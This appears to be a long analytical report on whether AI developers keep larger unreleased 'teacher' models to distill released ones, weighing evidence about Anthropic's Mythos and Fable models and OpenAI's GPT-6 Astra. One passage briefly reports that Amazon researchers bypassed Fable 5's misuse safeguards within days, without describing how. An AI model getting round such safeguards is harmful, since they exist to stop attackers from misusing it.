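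The lost revenue may also be impossible to recover later. In Anthropic's own comparison, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on most tests of coding and scientific work. If Anthropic had waited until September to put a Mythos-class model on general sale, it would have faced a strong rival immediately. Instead, it released Fable 5 in June and had nearly three months on the market before GPT-6 Astra came out, minus the 19 days of the suspension.

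The pressure to sell depends on how a company makes money. Thompson argued that Meta should give its Muse models away because doing so would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than it would hurt Meta, which earns its money from advertising and has no enterprise AI business.

Developers also learn from customers. Dianne Na Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, told Nolan that Fable 5 might block some harmless requests at first and that the company would improve its safeguards after launch. Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of the release. Internal testers could have found some of these problems, but they are few and use the model differently from customers.

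A developer can get part of this feedback by releasing a smaller model. In April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards against cyberattacks and said that lessons from their use would help it release Mythos-class models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. This approach works for testing classifiers but reveals much less about what customers would do with the larger model's extra abilities.

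### Danger or cost?

Some people doubted that danger was Anthropic's real reason for restricting Mythos Preview. The leaked draft announcement had described the coming Mythos model as very expensive to serve. In the weeks around the April launch, users complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved its chips to Mythos. Anthropic denied changing Claude to free up chips for Mythos. Even if that is true, Anthropic may have lacked enough chips to offer Mythos to everyone.

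The timing of Fable 5's release also invites suspicion. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. It had also filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the release, a time when a new flagship product would have been especially welcome. Penn attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards.

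The contradiction has a partial explanation. On 2 June, Anthropic was describing safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to leave legitimate work alone. Fable 5's safeguards were less precise, because Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. It had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. So it may have released a cruder version than the one it had in mind. Even so, the 2 June statement is hard to reconcile with a launch seven days later.

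The best evidence that danger influenced the decision comes from after the release. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, but anyone can buy Fable 5.2, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. The two should cost about the same to run, so a shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic restricts only the version with fewer safeguards.

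The government's export controls are weaker evidence. They show that officials took the risk seriously. But Anthropic found that much less capable models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report, so the incident is little evidence of how dangerous Mythos-class models are.

Anthropic's offer of $100 million in free usage to Glasswing is harder to interpret. At Mythos Preview's price, that would buy 800 billion output tokens. Anthropic clearly had enough chips for heavy use by a few organisations, but it may not have had enough for all its customers.

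Most likely, the danger was real and would have stopped Anthropic from selling an unguarded Mythos Preview even with plenty of chips. The shortage probably meant that Anthropic lost fewer sales by waiting, since it could not have met the full demand anyway. Thompson takes a similar position. He mocked Anthropic's habit of promoting its models with warnings of disaster, but he supported using Mythos to fix software and presented the shortage as another reason to restrict it. Figures for Anthropic's spare computing capacity in April and June would help show how much each reason mattered.

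### Which reasons last

| Reason to hold a model back | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Scarce chips | More chips, or cheaper ways to serve the model |
| Copying by rivals | Rivals reaching the same level, or much better defences |
| Misuse | Good enough safeguards, or equally dangerous models becoming common |
| Poor value | Very little, because newer models keep raising the standard |
| Failed alignment tests | Successful retraining |

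Scarce chips, copying and misuse are usually temporary reasons to withhold a model, but the delay can easily become permanent for an individual model. By the time the developer has the chips or the safeguards, it often has a better model to sell. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, although customers got a model of the same class after nine weeks. The delay for each level of ability is therefore a better measure of how far the public is behind than the number of unreleased models, which would exaggerate the gap.

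A more lasting reason to withhold a model could be to protect the company's own software products. Thompson expects Anthropic and OpenAI to compete directly with software companies and notes that keeping their best models to themselves would fit that plan. A better model would give them a larger advantage over competitors who can't buy it. However, both companies still sell very capable models to anyone, including those competitors, so they have done little of this so far.

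The most convincing reason to keep a teacher internal permanently is that it costs too much to serve for the small advantage customers would notice. It can still be useful internally if it predicts text well enough to improve a student. Once the student is on sale, there is even less reason to sell the teacher, because the student offers most of the same quality at a lower price.

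## How to judge from outside whether a released model had a larger teacher

Developers have little reason to announce a teacher they keep internal, so an outside analyst usually has to combine a few public statements with indirect clues. Most of these clues are about the released model rather than the teacher.

### Start with the exact claim

A useful claim names both models, gives a date, and covers the teacher's size, its use in training, and whether it had been released. One such claim is that, on 5 April 2025, Meta had a model called Behemoth that was larger than Maverick, had used it to train Maverick, and had not released it. Each part of the claim needs its own evidence.

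The analyst should also write down the main alternatives, which are a larger teacher that the public can use and no larger teacher. A clue is useful only if it would be less likely under at least one of these.

### Grade the direct evidence

| Evidence, strongest first | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer names the teacher and the student | Meta on Behemoth and Maverick | Important details may be missing |
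| The developer confirms part of the claim | Anthropic on Model 2, which its staff use for "data generation" | The rest is a guess |
| A named insider describes what happened | Yann LeCun on Llama 4's benchmarks | The insider may have a motive or lack first-hand knowledge |
| Anonymous insiders describe it | Newspaper reports that Behemoth disappointed Meta | Readers can't judge who is speaking or why |
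| An outsider infers it from price, speed, scores or timing | Erdil's view that GPT-4o probably learned from a larger model | Other explanations often fit as well |

Sworn testimony is among the strongest evidence of whether a released model had a larger teacher, because lying under oath is a crime. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

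Several reports may come from one source. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives GPT-4o about 200 billion parameters, but it repeats Erdil's estimate. Alan D. Thompson publishes size estimates for many models based on prices and benchmark scores, so those estimates can't confirm a conclusion that an analyst has drawn from the same data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the better practice of recording a confidence level beside each estimate.

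A company may have good evidence that another company distilled its model. Anthropic, for example, linked more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, citing shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. But only the company itself has the records when it distills its own model.

### What silence means

A developer's silence about a teacher is weak evidence either way. Meta's model card for Scout and Maverick names no teacher, so someone who read only the card might have concluded that there wasn't one. But most developers publish little about training, so failing to deny a teacher doesn't show that there was one. If a developer would stay silent 95% of the time with an unreleased teacher and 90% of the time without one, its silence should barely change anyone's mind.

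Silence about teachers is more informative when a developer usually names them. If Mistral published another detailed recipe and mentioned no teacher, that would be fair evidence that it hadn't used one. An explicit denial is stronger evidence, but a company that denies using one named model as a teacher may have used another.

### Inferring size from price and speed

An analyst can estimate a model's maximum size from its price and speed. The analyst records the output speed and price for short prompts, calculates how fast and cheaply the developer's likely chips could serve models of various sizes, and rules out the sizes that could not match that speed without losing money at that price. The true size is probably smaller than the largest size left, because the price usually includes a profit.

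Erdil's estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size depends heavily on the profit he assumed. Anthropic served Sonnet at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. With a very well optimised setup, that price might have covered the cost of serving even the original GPT-4, which had 1.8 trillion parameters, at the same speed. Erdil guessed 400 billion for Sonnet, mostly because Anthropic probably charged far more than its costs.

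Price is a noisy measure of a model's size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that size predicts price fairly well, but that providers' prices for the same model often differ by a factor of ten. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year, so a cheap model may be new rather than small.

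Speed can be even more misleading about a model's size. *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) found that heavy load could double the running time at some providers. If speed is inversely proportional to the square root of size, a model running at half its normal speed looks four times its actual size. Anthropic's fast mode, which runs a model at up to 2.5 times its normal speed, could make it look about a sixth of its actual size.

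Two newer methods estimate size from what a model has memorised. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models roughly 1,300 factual questions, many very obscure. Facts take up space in a model's parameters, and across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. In tests on open models, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but a 90% range extends about threefold in each direction. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) instead asked models for the next word in passages from 37 famous texts and calculated a minimum size.

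Both methods can be far off. Li's method estimated Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion parameters, but the model has 109 billion. Nikolić's method gave a minimum of 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo v2 Pro, a ninth of the true figure. Refusals also distort Li's estimates. The method estimates Claude Opus 4.8 at about a quarter of the size of Opus 4.5, probably because Opus 4.8 declines to answer more often.

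An estimate of the released model's size, even a perfect one, could show that the model is too small to be the developer's largest, but not that a larger model taught it.

### Why a strong small model proves little

A small model's excellent scores don't prove that it had a much larger teacher, because small models improve quickly in general. Li cites a finding that the ability a developer can fit into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months. At that pace, an ordinary new model matches one ten times its size from a year earlier. Better data and more reinforcement learning can contribute to this improvement, with or without a larger teacher.

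A fairer comparison is with models of the same size and date whose training is public. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, Li found that open models of a given size gained about two points a month. A 24-point lead over a year-old model of the same size therefore only matches that trend.

Li found almost no such improvement over time in factual knowledge at a given size, which suggests that better training can't fit many more facts into the same number of parameters. If an apparently small model knows many obscure facts, the more likely explanation is that it is larger than it looks.

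Release dates are weak evidence too. A small model that appears just after a large one may have learned from it, or may only share its data and methods. A small model released before a large one may also have learned from it. Meta released Scout and Maverick while their teacher, Behemoth, was still training.

### Testing for shared lineage

The most relevant test comes from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. It compares the suspected student with an earlier version of the same model. For text written by each candidate teacher, the analyst calculates:

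score = average log probability per token under the student − the same average under the earlier version

Suppose candidate A's text has an average log-probability of −1.2 under the earlier version and −0.8 under the student, while candidate B's text has −0.7 and −0.6. B's text is more predictable under the student, but it was already easy to predict under the earlier version. A's score is the increase of 0.4 and B's is the increase of 0.1, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

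Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small students from known teachers, and the test picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to leave a detectable trace. The test also ranked DeepSeek's R1 first among ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. But accuracy fell to zero when the researchers used only R1's final answers without its reasoning, which is a serious limitation when developers hide their models' reasoning.

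An unreleased teacher creates a bigger problem because the analyst can't include it among the candidates, so the test has to determine that none of them is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues measured how well a test does this by removing the true teacher from the list in half the cases, so that guessing would score 50%. The test was right 83% of the time when they had calibrated it on other students of the same teacher, but only 61% of the time for an unfamiliar teacher. When an unfamiliar teacher was missing from the list, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

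The test also needs the student's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student. The researchers had no such version for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and called their result for those models highly uncertain.

Output fingerprints have a similar weakness. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open models 250 fixed prompts and compared each model's 20 most likely next tokens. They then looked for the base models of five of DeepSeek's R1 students. The right base was always in the top two but came first only once. When they removed it from the list, another model from the base's developer came first in all five cases.

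Two models can also resemble each other because they were trained on the same data. In Wu and colleagues' tests, separately trained models with identical training data had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for models fine-tuned from a known base and 0.22 for unrelated models. One company's models often share data, so a strong resemblance between them doesn't show that one taught the other.

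Li looks for mistakes that models share. Two independently trained models almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions they both got wrong. However, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared many wrong answers with four models from different companies. Li suggests that it was trained on a mixture of their outputs, which would make it hard to identify any one teacher.

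Most other tests also require access to the suspected teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) requires the student's parameters and query access to the teacher, and it tests only image models. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) looks for grammatical patterns that a student shares with one of a fixed list of teachers. *Stemma* (2026) compares a suspect model with a known source model.

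Two kinds of test can run without access to the teacher. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tries to determine whether a particular question was in a student's distillation data, but this doesn't identify the teacher. Desai and colleagues asked AI models to name the developer behind a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. An internal teacher and its student come from the same developer, so this method can't tell them apart.

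Text attribution is more useful when the teacher belongs to another company. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the three best detectors each attributed at least 89% of its texts to Claude. A detector may default to a famous developer when it can't identify a new model. But the detectors also found some of Claude's distinctive habits, such as dry wit, far more often in K3's texts than in those of earlier Kimi models.

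A model that lacks a teacher's habits may still have been trained on that teacher's outputs. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained an American model on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a 100-point scale, the teacher was 45 points more censored on politically sensitive questions about China than on matched questions about other countries. The student showed no such gap. The distillation data covered only finance, so broader data might have transferred more of the teacher's habits.

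### When a model gives a rival's name

A model can learn to call itself Claude or ChatGPT from conversations posted online, so the name doesn't prove that it was distilled from either one, though people often treat it as proof. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a survey of 102 models in which 36 gave another model's name at least once. Asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists an earlier case in which Google's Gemini-Pro called itself Wenxin, a Baidu model.

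The answers also depend on how the user asks. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* describes a controlled study by Greenblatt in which one phrasing produced most of the false claims to be Claude. A developer can also train the evidence away. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found that Phi-4, which Microsoft designed to learn from GPT outputs, did not score highest on a test for identity leaks, and suggests that its developers had cleaned the relevant data.

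Even if a released model's statements about its teacher were reliable, they would usually point to a rival's public model, so they wouldn't show that the developer had a larger model of its own.

### Combining the clues

Suppose an analyst assessing a newly released model estimates an 80% chance that the developer had a larger model at the time, a 75% chance that the developer would have used such a model as a teacher, and a 50% chance that such a teacher would still be unreleased. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of a larger, unreleased teacher. The same estimates give a 30% chance of a larger teacher that has been released and a 40% chance of no larger teacher.

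The analyst then sees that the model is cheap. Suppose a low price is 80% likely if the model had a larger teacher, whether or not that teacher was released, and 40% likely if it didn't. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching percentage gives 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. Dividing each result by their total, 0.64, gives the new probabilities.

| Possibility | At the start | After seeing the low price | After wrongly counting four separate clues |
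|---|---|---|---|
| Larger teacher, unreleased | 30% | 37.5% | 48% |
| Larger teacher, on sale | 30% | 37.5% | 48% |
| No larger teacher | 40% | 25% | 4% |

In the last column, the analyst adds three more clues and gives each the same weight as the price: the model is fast, a public table lists it as small, and a news article calls it distilled. The resulting 96% probability of a larger teacher is too high because these clues are not independent of the price. Cheap models are usually fast, and the people who wrote the table and the article were looking at the same price and speed.

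Once the analyst knows the price, high speed might be 90% likely with a larger teacher and 85% likely without one. The table and the article might be equally likely either way. The chance of an unreleased teacher then rises only from 37.5% to 38%. Even the mistaken calculation leaves that chance below 50%, because none of the four clues helps show whether the teacher has been released.

Nikolić faced the same problem when comparing the sizes of two models. A model that is unusually good at *Alice in Wonderland* will do well on passages of every length from that book, so Nikolić's statistical test treats all the results from one text as a single block.

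Direct evidence would change the estimate much more. If a named former employee said that the model had a larger, unreleased teacher, and we thought such a statement was 20% likely if the claim were true and 1% likely if it were false, the probability that the claim is true would rise from 38% to about 92%. A second newspaper quoting the same person would add almost no further evidence.

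## Evidence of unreleased teachers at OpenAI

OpenAI has published nothing as explicit as Meta's announcement of Behemoth. Most of the evidence from 2024 and 2025 comes from anonymous insiders or outside guesswork. The best evidence is a form that OpenAI published in September 2026 to comply with EU law.

### Strawberry and Orion

In August 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a reasoning model called Strawberry and a large language model called Orion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Strawberry AI is reportedly the secret sauce behind next-gen Orion*. The Information's sources said OpenAI was using the larger version of Strawberry to generate training data for Orion and planned to put a smaller version into ChatGPT.

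The sources were anonymous, but they were right about the products. OpenAI released Strawberry as o1 the following month (Metz, 2024) and Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In the GPT-4.5 launch announcement, OpenAI said it had developed ways to train larger models with data derived from smaller ones, and credited these methods with making the model better at conversation. This supports the report but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI didn't mention Strawberry.

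If the report was right, the teacher was probably much smaller than the student. OpenAI reportedly built o1 on GPT-4o, which Erdil estimated had about 200 billion parameters, while GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI had released. A small reasoning model can still write useful text for a large one because it uses far more computation on each answer. For example, o3-mini outscored GPT-4.5 in competition mathematics.

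OpenAI may also have released the bigger Strawberry. By the end of 2024, it was selling the most powerful version of o1 in a $200-a-month subscription. That version could have been the bigger Strawberry or a later model.

OpenAI could have kept using GPT-4.5 as a teacher for smaller models after removing it from the API, but that is a guess.

### What SemiAnalysis reported

*Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, December 2024) describes an unreleased teacher at Anthropic rather than OpenAI. According to the article, Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus to improve a smaller model instead of releasing Opus.

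They wrote that GPT-4 had let OpenAI make better synthetic data than its rivals until the rivals caught up, but GPT-4 was on sale, so it was not an unreleased teacher. They also wrote that OpenAI had been using models to judge training data for a year or two, and they disputed reports that Orion had failed.

Patel and colleagues argued that it can make sense to keep a large model internal because the developer can recover some of the training cost by using it to develop other models, even if serving it to customers would be uneconomic. This reasoning applies to every large developer, so it is little evidence about OpenAI in particular.

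By contrast, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* argues that if OpenAI or Anthropic had a dramatically better large model, the company would have sold it at a high price, since some customers were already paying $200 a month for o1. OpenAI soon did much the same with Orion, which it released as GPT-4.5 to its $200-a-month subscribers and to developers at many times GPT-4o's price. Since OpenAI was willing to sell a slow, expensive model with modest advantages, it had less reason to hide a better one.

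### The GPT-5 rumour

In January 2025, Alberto Romero suggested in The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was using it only to teach smaller models. Romero had no inside information and called the idea "pure speculation". The argument had four parts:

1. SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was using Claude 3.5 Opus in this way.
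2. OpenAI was under the same pressure to cut costs, because it was serving about 300 million people a week.
3. Erdil thought that GPT-4o had probably learned from a larger model.
4. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it.

Romero thought OpenAI might never release GPT-5. He suggested that OpenAI might also keep the model internal to avoid deciding whether it qualified as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company's agreement with Microsoft excluded.

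The third point was weak even at the time, because GPT-4o could have been distilled from the original GPT-4, which the public could already use and which had about nine times as many parameters as Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o.

Later events counted against the rest. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which summarises a report by The Information, says that as recently as June OpenAI had no model in development that it considered good enough for the name. If so, OpenAI had no finished GPT-5 to hide in January. The disappointing model in the *Journal*'s report was probably Orion, which OpenAI put on sale within two months of Romero's essay.

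Just before GPT-5 came out, Romero claimed in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5* to have been right about everything except the teacher's identity. Romero wrote that the real teacher was "an unnamed model they keep in the shadows". The revised claim is much harder to test because almost any internal model would fit it.

### The stronger o3

Romero's new claim drew on the same report by The Information. In December 2024, OpenAI had published impressive test results for its reasoning model o3. Two people involved in its development said most of the gains disappeared when researchers turned it into a version that could chat with customers.

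There is good evidence that OpenAI had a stronger version of o3 than the one it released. The organisation behind ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024 and confirmed that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model. The evidence that the preview taught the public version is weaker. The Decoder calls the preview a "teacher model" and reports that it received much more computing power and had direct access to the web and to code. But OpenAI may have trained the preview further for conversation, which would not be distillation.

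Reports also differ on the teacher's size. Romero describes it as larger than the public o3, but The Decoder's summary of the same reporting describes o1 and o3 as based on GPT-4o. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* also concludes that the original o3 was probably GPT-4o with more post-training. The teacher, if it was one, most likely had about as many parameters as its student.

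The stronger o3 probably got its advantage from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, added to a base model that OpenAI already sold. That would make it a very different kind of teacher from Behemoth, which required an enormous pretraining run. Its existence would show that OpenAI had unreleased abilities, but not that it had hidden a giant model. Treating every report of an OpenAI "teacher" as evidence of a giant model will therefore lead to overestimates of the company's hidden pretraining compute.

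### What OpenAI said in public

OpenAI has been fairly open about training models on other models' outputs. In October 2024, it began offering customers a distillation service, which let them fine-tune a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, on answers from a stronger one, such as GPT-4o or o1-preview. All the teachers in this service were commercially available, so it is evidence of OpenAI's methods but not of unreleased models.

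In August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss for anyone to download. It said their training used techniques informed by its most advanced internal models, including o3. This could mean that internal models wrote some of the training data, or only that OpenAI reused methods it had developed for them. Two days later, at the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used earlier models such as o3 to create training material for GPT-5. OpenAI was already selling a version of o3 by then, and Bubeck did not describe a larger teacher.

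A model can also influence training by grading answers instead of writing them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI relied increasingly on a "universal verifier", which scores a model's responses during reinforcement learning, even in subjective areas such as creative writing. If the verifier is an unreleased model, it helps train released ones. But the verifier could be small, and a student that learns from its scores isn't learning to reproduce its outputs.

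OpenAI's formal documents were less informative. GPT-5 came out days after an EU rule on summaries of training data took effect, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI had published only a very brief description of the data. The paragraph on training data in the GPT-5.6 system card lists public data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers (OpenAI, 2026). It doesn't mention text written by models, but OpenAI had already talked about using such text, so the omission, like the one in Meta's model card, is little evidence that none was used.

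### The EU form for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI now publishes the summaries that EU law requires. The form for these summaries has one question about synthetic data from models on the market and another about synthetic data from any other models, including the developer's own unreleased ones.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and separately says that the company uses "specialized internal and third-party models". These specialized models provide extra data where training data is scarce, and may generate examples for reasoning, coding, safety and other purposes.

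This is the strongest evidence of unreleased teachers at OpenAI, because the company itself confirms that internal models produced training data for a product. It doesn't give the models' names or sizes, or say how much data they produced. The word "specialized" suggests narrow models rather than a giant general-purpose teacher. They may be like the specialists that DeepSeek and NVIDIA distilled into their main models. Those specialists are usually no larger than the student.

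A giant teacher could still go unreported on the form. The question is about which models generated synthetic data, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a model that only supplied soft targets for text written by people. Meta described Behemoth's teaching in roughly those terms.

OpenAI also states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, and it says the same of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). This is evidence against OpenAI having made any of the three by cutting down a larger model, as Mistral did with Ministral 3. It doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can train a new model from scratch on a teacher's outputs.

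Astra is much better than the teachers that OpenAI named. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists these scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model of the previous generation:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SRE-Bench (working out how compiled software works) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
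| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |

OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. A secret teacher could also have helped, but Astra could have reached its scores without one. Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable than its teachers, because it rewards solutions that work whether or not a teacher could have found them.

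### Did Astra teach Sol?

OpenAI used the name Sol for the flagship of its GPT-5.6 family and then for a cheaper model in its GPT-6 family. The GPT-6 flagship is Astra, and GPT-6 Sol launched at a fifth of Astra's price.

OpenAI has certainly used a model like Astra as a teacher in an experiment. According to 新智元, the stronger model in OpenAI's study of distillation by rivals was an Astra-level teacher. O'Shei reports that the students learned coding and defensive security. OpenAI therefore knows how much a teacher's exact reasoning helps, and it can teach with all of Astra's hidden reasoning.

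OpenAI probably used Astra to train Sol. It already trains its flagship on text from older models, and Astra would be a better source for many tasks. OpenAI also had Astra before customers did. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discussed the model publicly on 18 August 2026, about two weeks before launch. But this is an inference from what OpenAI could do, and Sol's low price is only weak additional evidence.

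Even if Astra did teach Sol, customers can buy both, so Astra would now be a released teacher, like Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. An EU form for Sol could help settle whether Astra taught it, because OpenAI would have to name Astra if Astra had generated synthetic data for Sol.

An earlier story about GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't establish that it was a distillation teacher. Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, after receiving only a brief prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol did the work of an engineer: it found the training settings, selected the GPUs and ran the script. Luna would be Sol's student only if it also trained on Sol's text, probabilities or scores.

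### Is there a larger model inside OpenAI?

OpenAI has acknowledged several unreleased models but has not described any of them as a giant teacher. Astra went on sale soon after OpenAI first discussed it. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, appears to have been an update to Astra. The unreleased model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was very capable, but that doesn't show that it was large or that OpenAI used it as a teacher.

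Hardware may have given OpenAI a reason to keep a very large model internal. In a forum post written when Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were the largest flagships, Vladimir Nesov argued that NVIDIA's systems were about a year behind in serving models with trillions of parameters. Without another source of chips, OpenAI would struggle to sell a flagship as large as its rivals' for most of the period until late 2028 or 2029. OpenAI could have responded by training a very large model and using it only as a teacher, but it could equally have decided not to train one, so the argument is very weak evidence that an unreleased teacher exists.

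### Established, likely and unsupported

| Claim | Assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains new models on text from earlier ones | Established | OpenAI names three of the earlier models |
| Unreleased models wrote some training data for GPT-6 Astra | Established, but their sizes are unknown | OpenAI's answer on the EU form |
| Strawberry wrote training data for Orion | Likely | Anonymous sources who were right about both products |
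| An unreleased o3 taught the public o3 | Plausible, but probably not a larger model | Anonymous sources and the gap in test scores |
| Astra taught the cheaper Sol models | Likely, but Astra is on sale | OpenAI's experiment with an Astra-level teacher |
| OpenAI was hiding a finished GPT-5 in January 2025 | Very unlikely | Reports that no model deserved the name by June |
| A giant pretrained model that OpenAI never released taught one of its products | Unsupported | Other explanations fit all the evidence above |

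## Evidence of unreleased teachers at Anthropic

Anthropic has confirmed that unreleased models wrote some of the training data for Claude Opus 5, a model it sells. It disclosed this on the same EU form that OpenAI filled in for GPT-6 Astra, but did not give the unreleased models' names or sizes. There is weaker evidence for two better-known stories about named teachers, Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

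### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic sold two versions of its mid-sized model Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, one from June 2024 and an improved one from October. It had also advertised a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but removed mention of it from its website in November. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that this was a marketing decision to list only available models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that Anthropic still planned to release 3.5 Opus but wouldn't commit to a date, according to the Bloomberg article quoted in Willison (2024).

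A month later, Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus, that it performed well, and that Anthropic had used it to improve the October version of Sonnet, which they called the "new Claude 3.5 Sonnet". They said Opus wrote synthetic data and helped with reward modelling, which means scoring Sonnet's answers during reinforcement learning. Only writing the data would count as distillation. They wrote that the new Sonnet was much better and cost about the same to run.

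In January 2025, Amodei denied rumours of this kind in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that Anthropic had not trained 3.5 Sonnet "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model".

His dates point to the June version. He put Sonnet's training 9 to 12 months before the essay, between about January and April 2024. He also described 3.5 Sonnet as coming out 15 months after GPT-4, which means June. Any extra training for the October version would have been more recent. However, he also wrote that Sonnet was still well ahead of DeepSeek-V3 on many tests. DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, and by then the Sonnet on sale was the October version.

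Both accounts can therefore be true. Anthropic could have trained the June version without Opus and then used Opus to improve it. The rumour was about the October version, so on this reading Amodei's denial did not address what Patel and colleagues had claimed. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took the denial to cover synthetic data from 3.5 Opus, as most readers probably did.

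Amodei had a reason to deny the rumour. He was arguing that DeepSeek's reported $6 million was less remarkable than it looked, because Sonnet had cost only "a few $10M's" to train. If a much more expensive Opus had taught Sonnet, his figure would have covered only the student. On the other hand, he knew how Anthropic had trained Sonnet, while Patel and colleagues named no source. He could also have made his point about cost without the denial, and many of his staff would have known if it was false.

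The two accounts also fit different assumptions about how well 3.5 Opus turned out. Amodei wrote that AI companies use some of their spare chips to train larger models that are "not yet ready" or that take more than one try to get right. He didn't mention Opus there, but if the model was disappointing, that would explain why it wasn't released at least as well as if it was successful and Anthropic chose to keep it internal.

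The claim that 3.5 Opus taught Sonnet is more likely false than true. It is too weak to support claims about other companies, although Romero used it as the first step in the theory that OpenAI was hiding GPT-5.

### Data generation with Mythos Preview

The main evidence about Mythos Preview is the April 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic mentioned heavy internal use of the model for "data generation" but did not name a student model.

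Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives 24 February as the day an early version became available for internal use.

| Later model | Release date in 2026 | Time since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 7 weeks |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 13 weeks |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 15 weeks |
| Opus 5 | 23 July | 21 weeks |

Seven weeks is long enough for Mythos Preview to write fine-tuning data for Opus 4.7, but probably too short for it to contribute much to pretraining. The other three models had more time. These intervals are only a rough guide, because the team training Mythos Preview could have collected text from it before other staff had access.

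Mythos Preview probably taught at least one publicly available model, although Anthropic has not said so, because it would be surprising if months of heavy data generation had contributed nothing to any of these models. But if the student was Fable 5, it was Mythos Preview's successor and a model of the same class, and the two may have been similar or equal in size.

### Was Opus 4.7 distilled from Mythos Preview?

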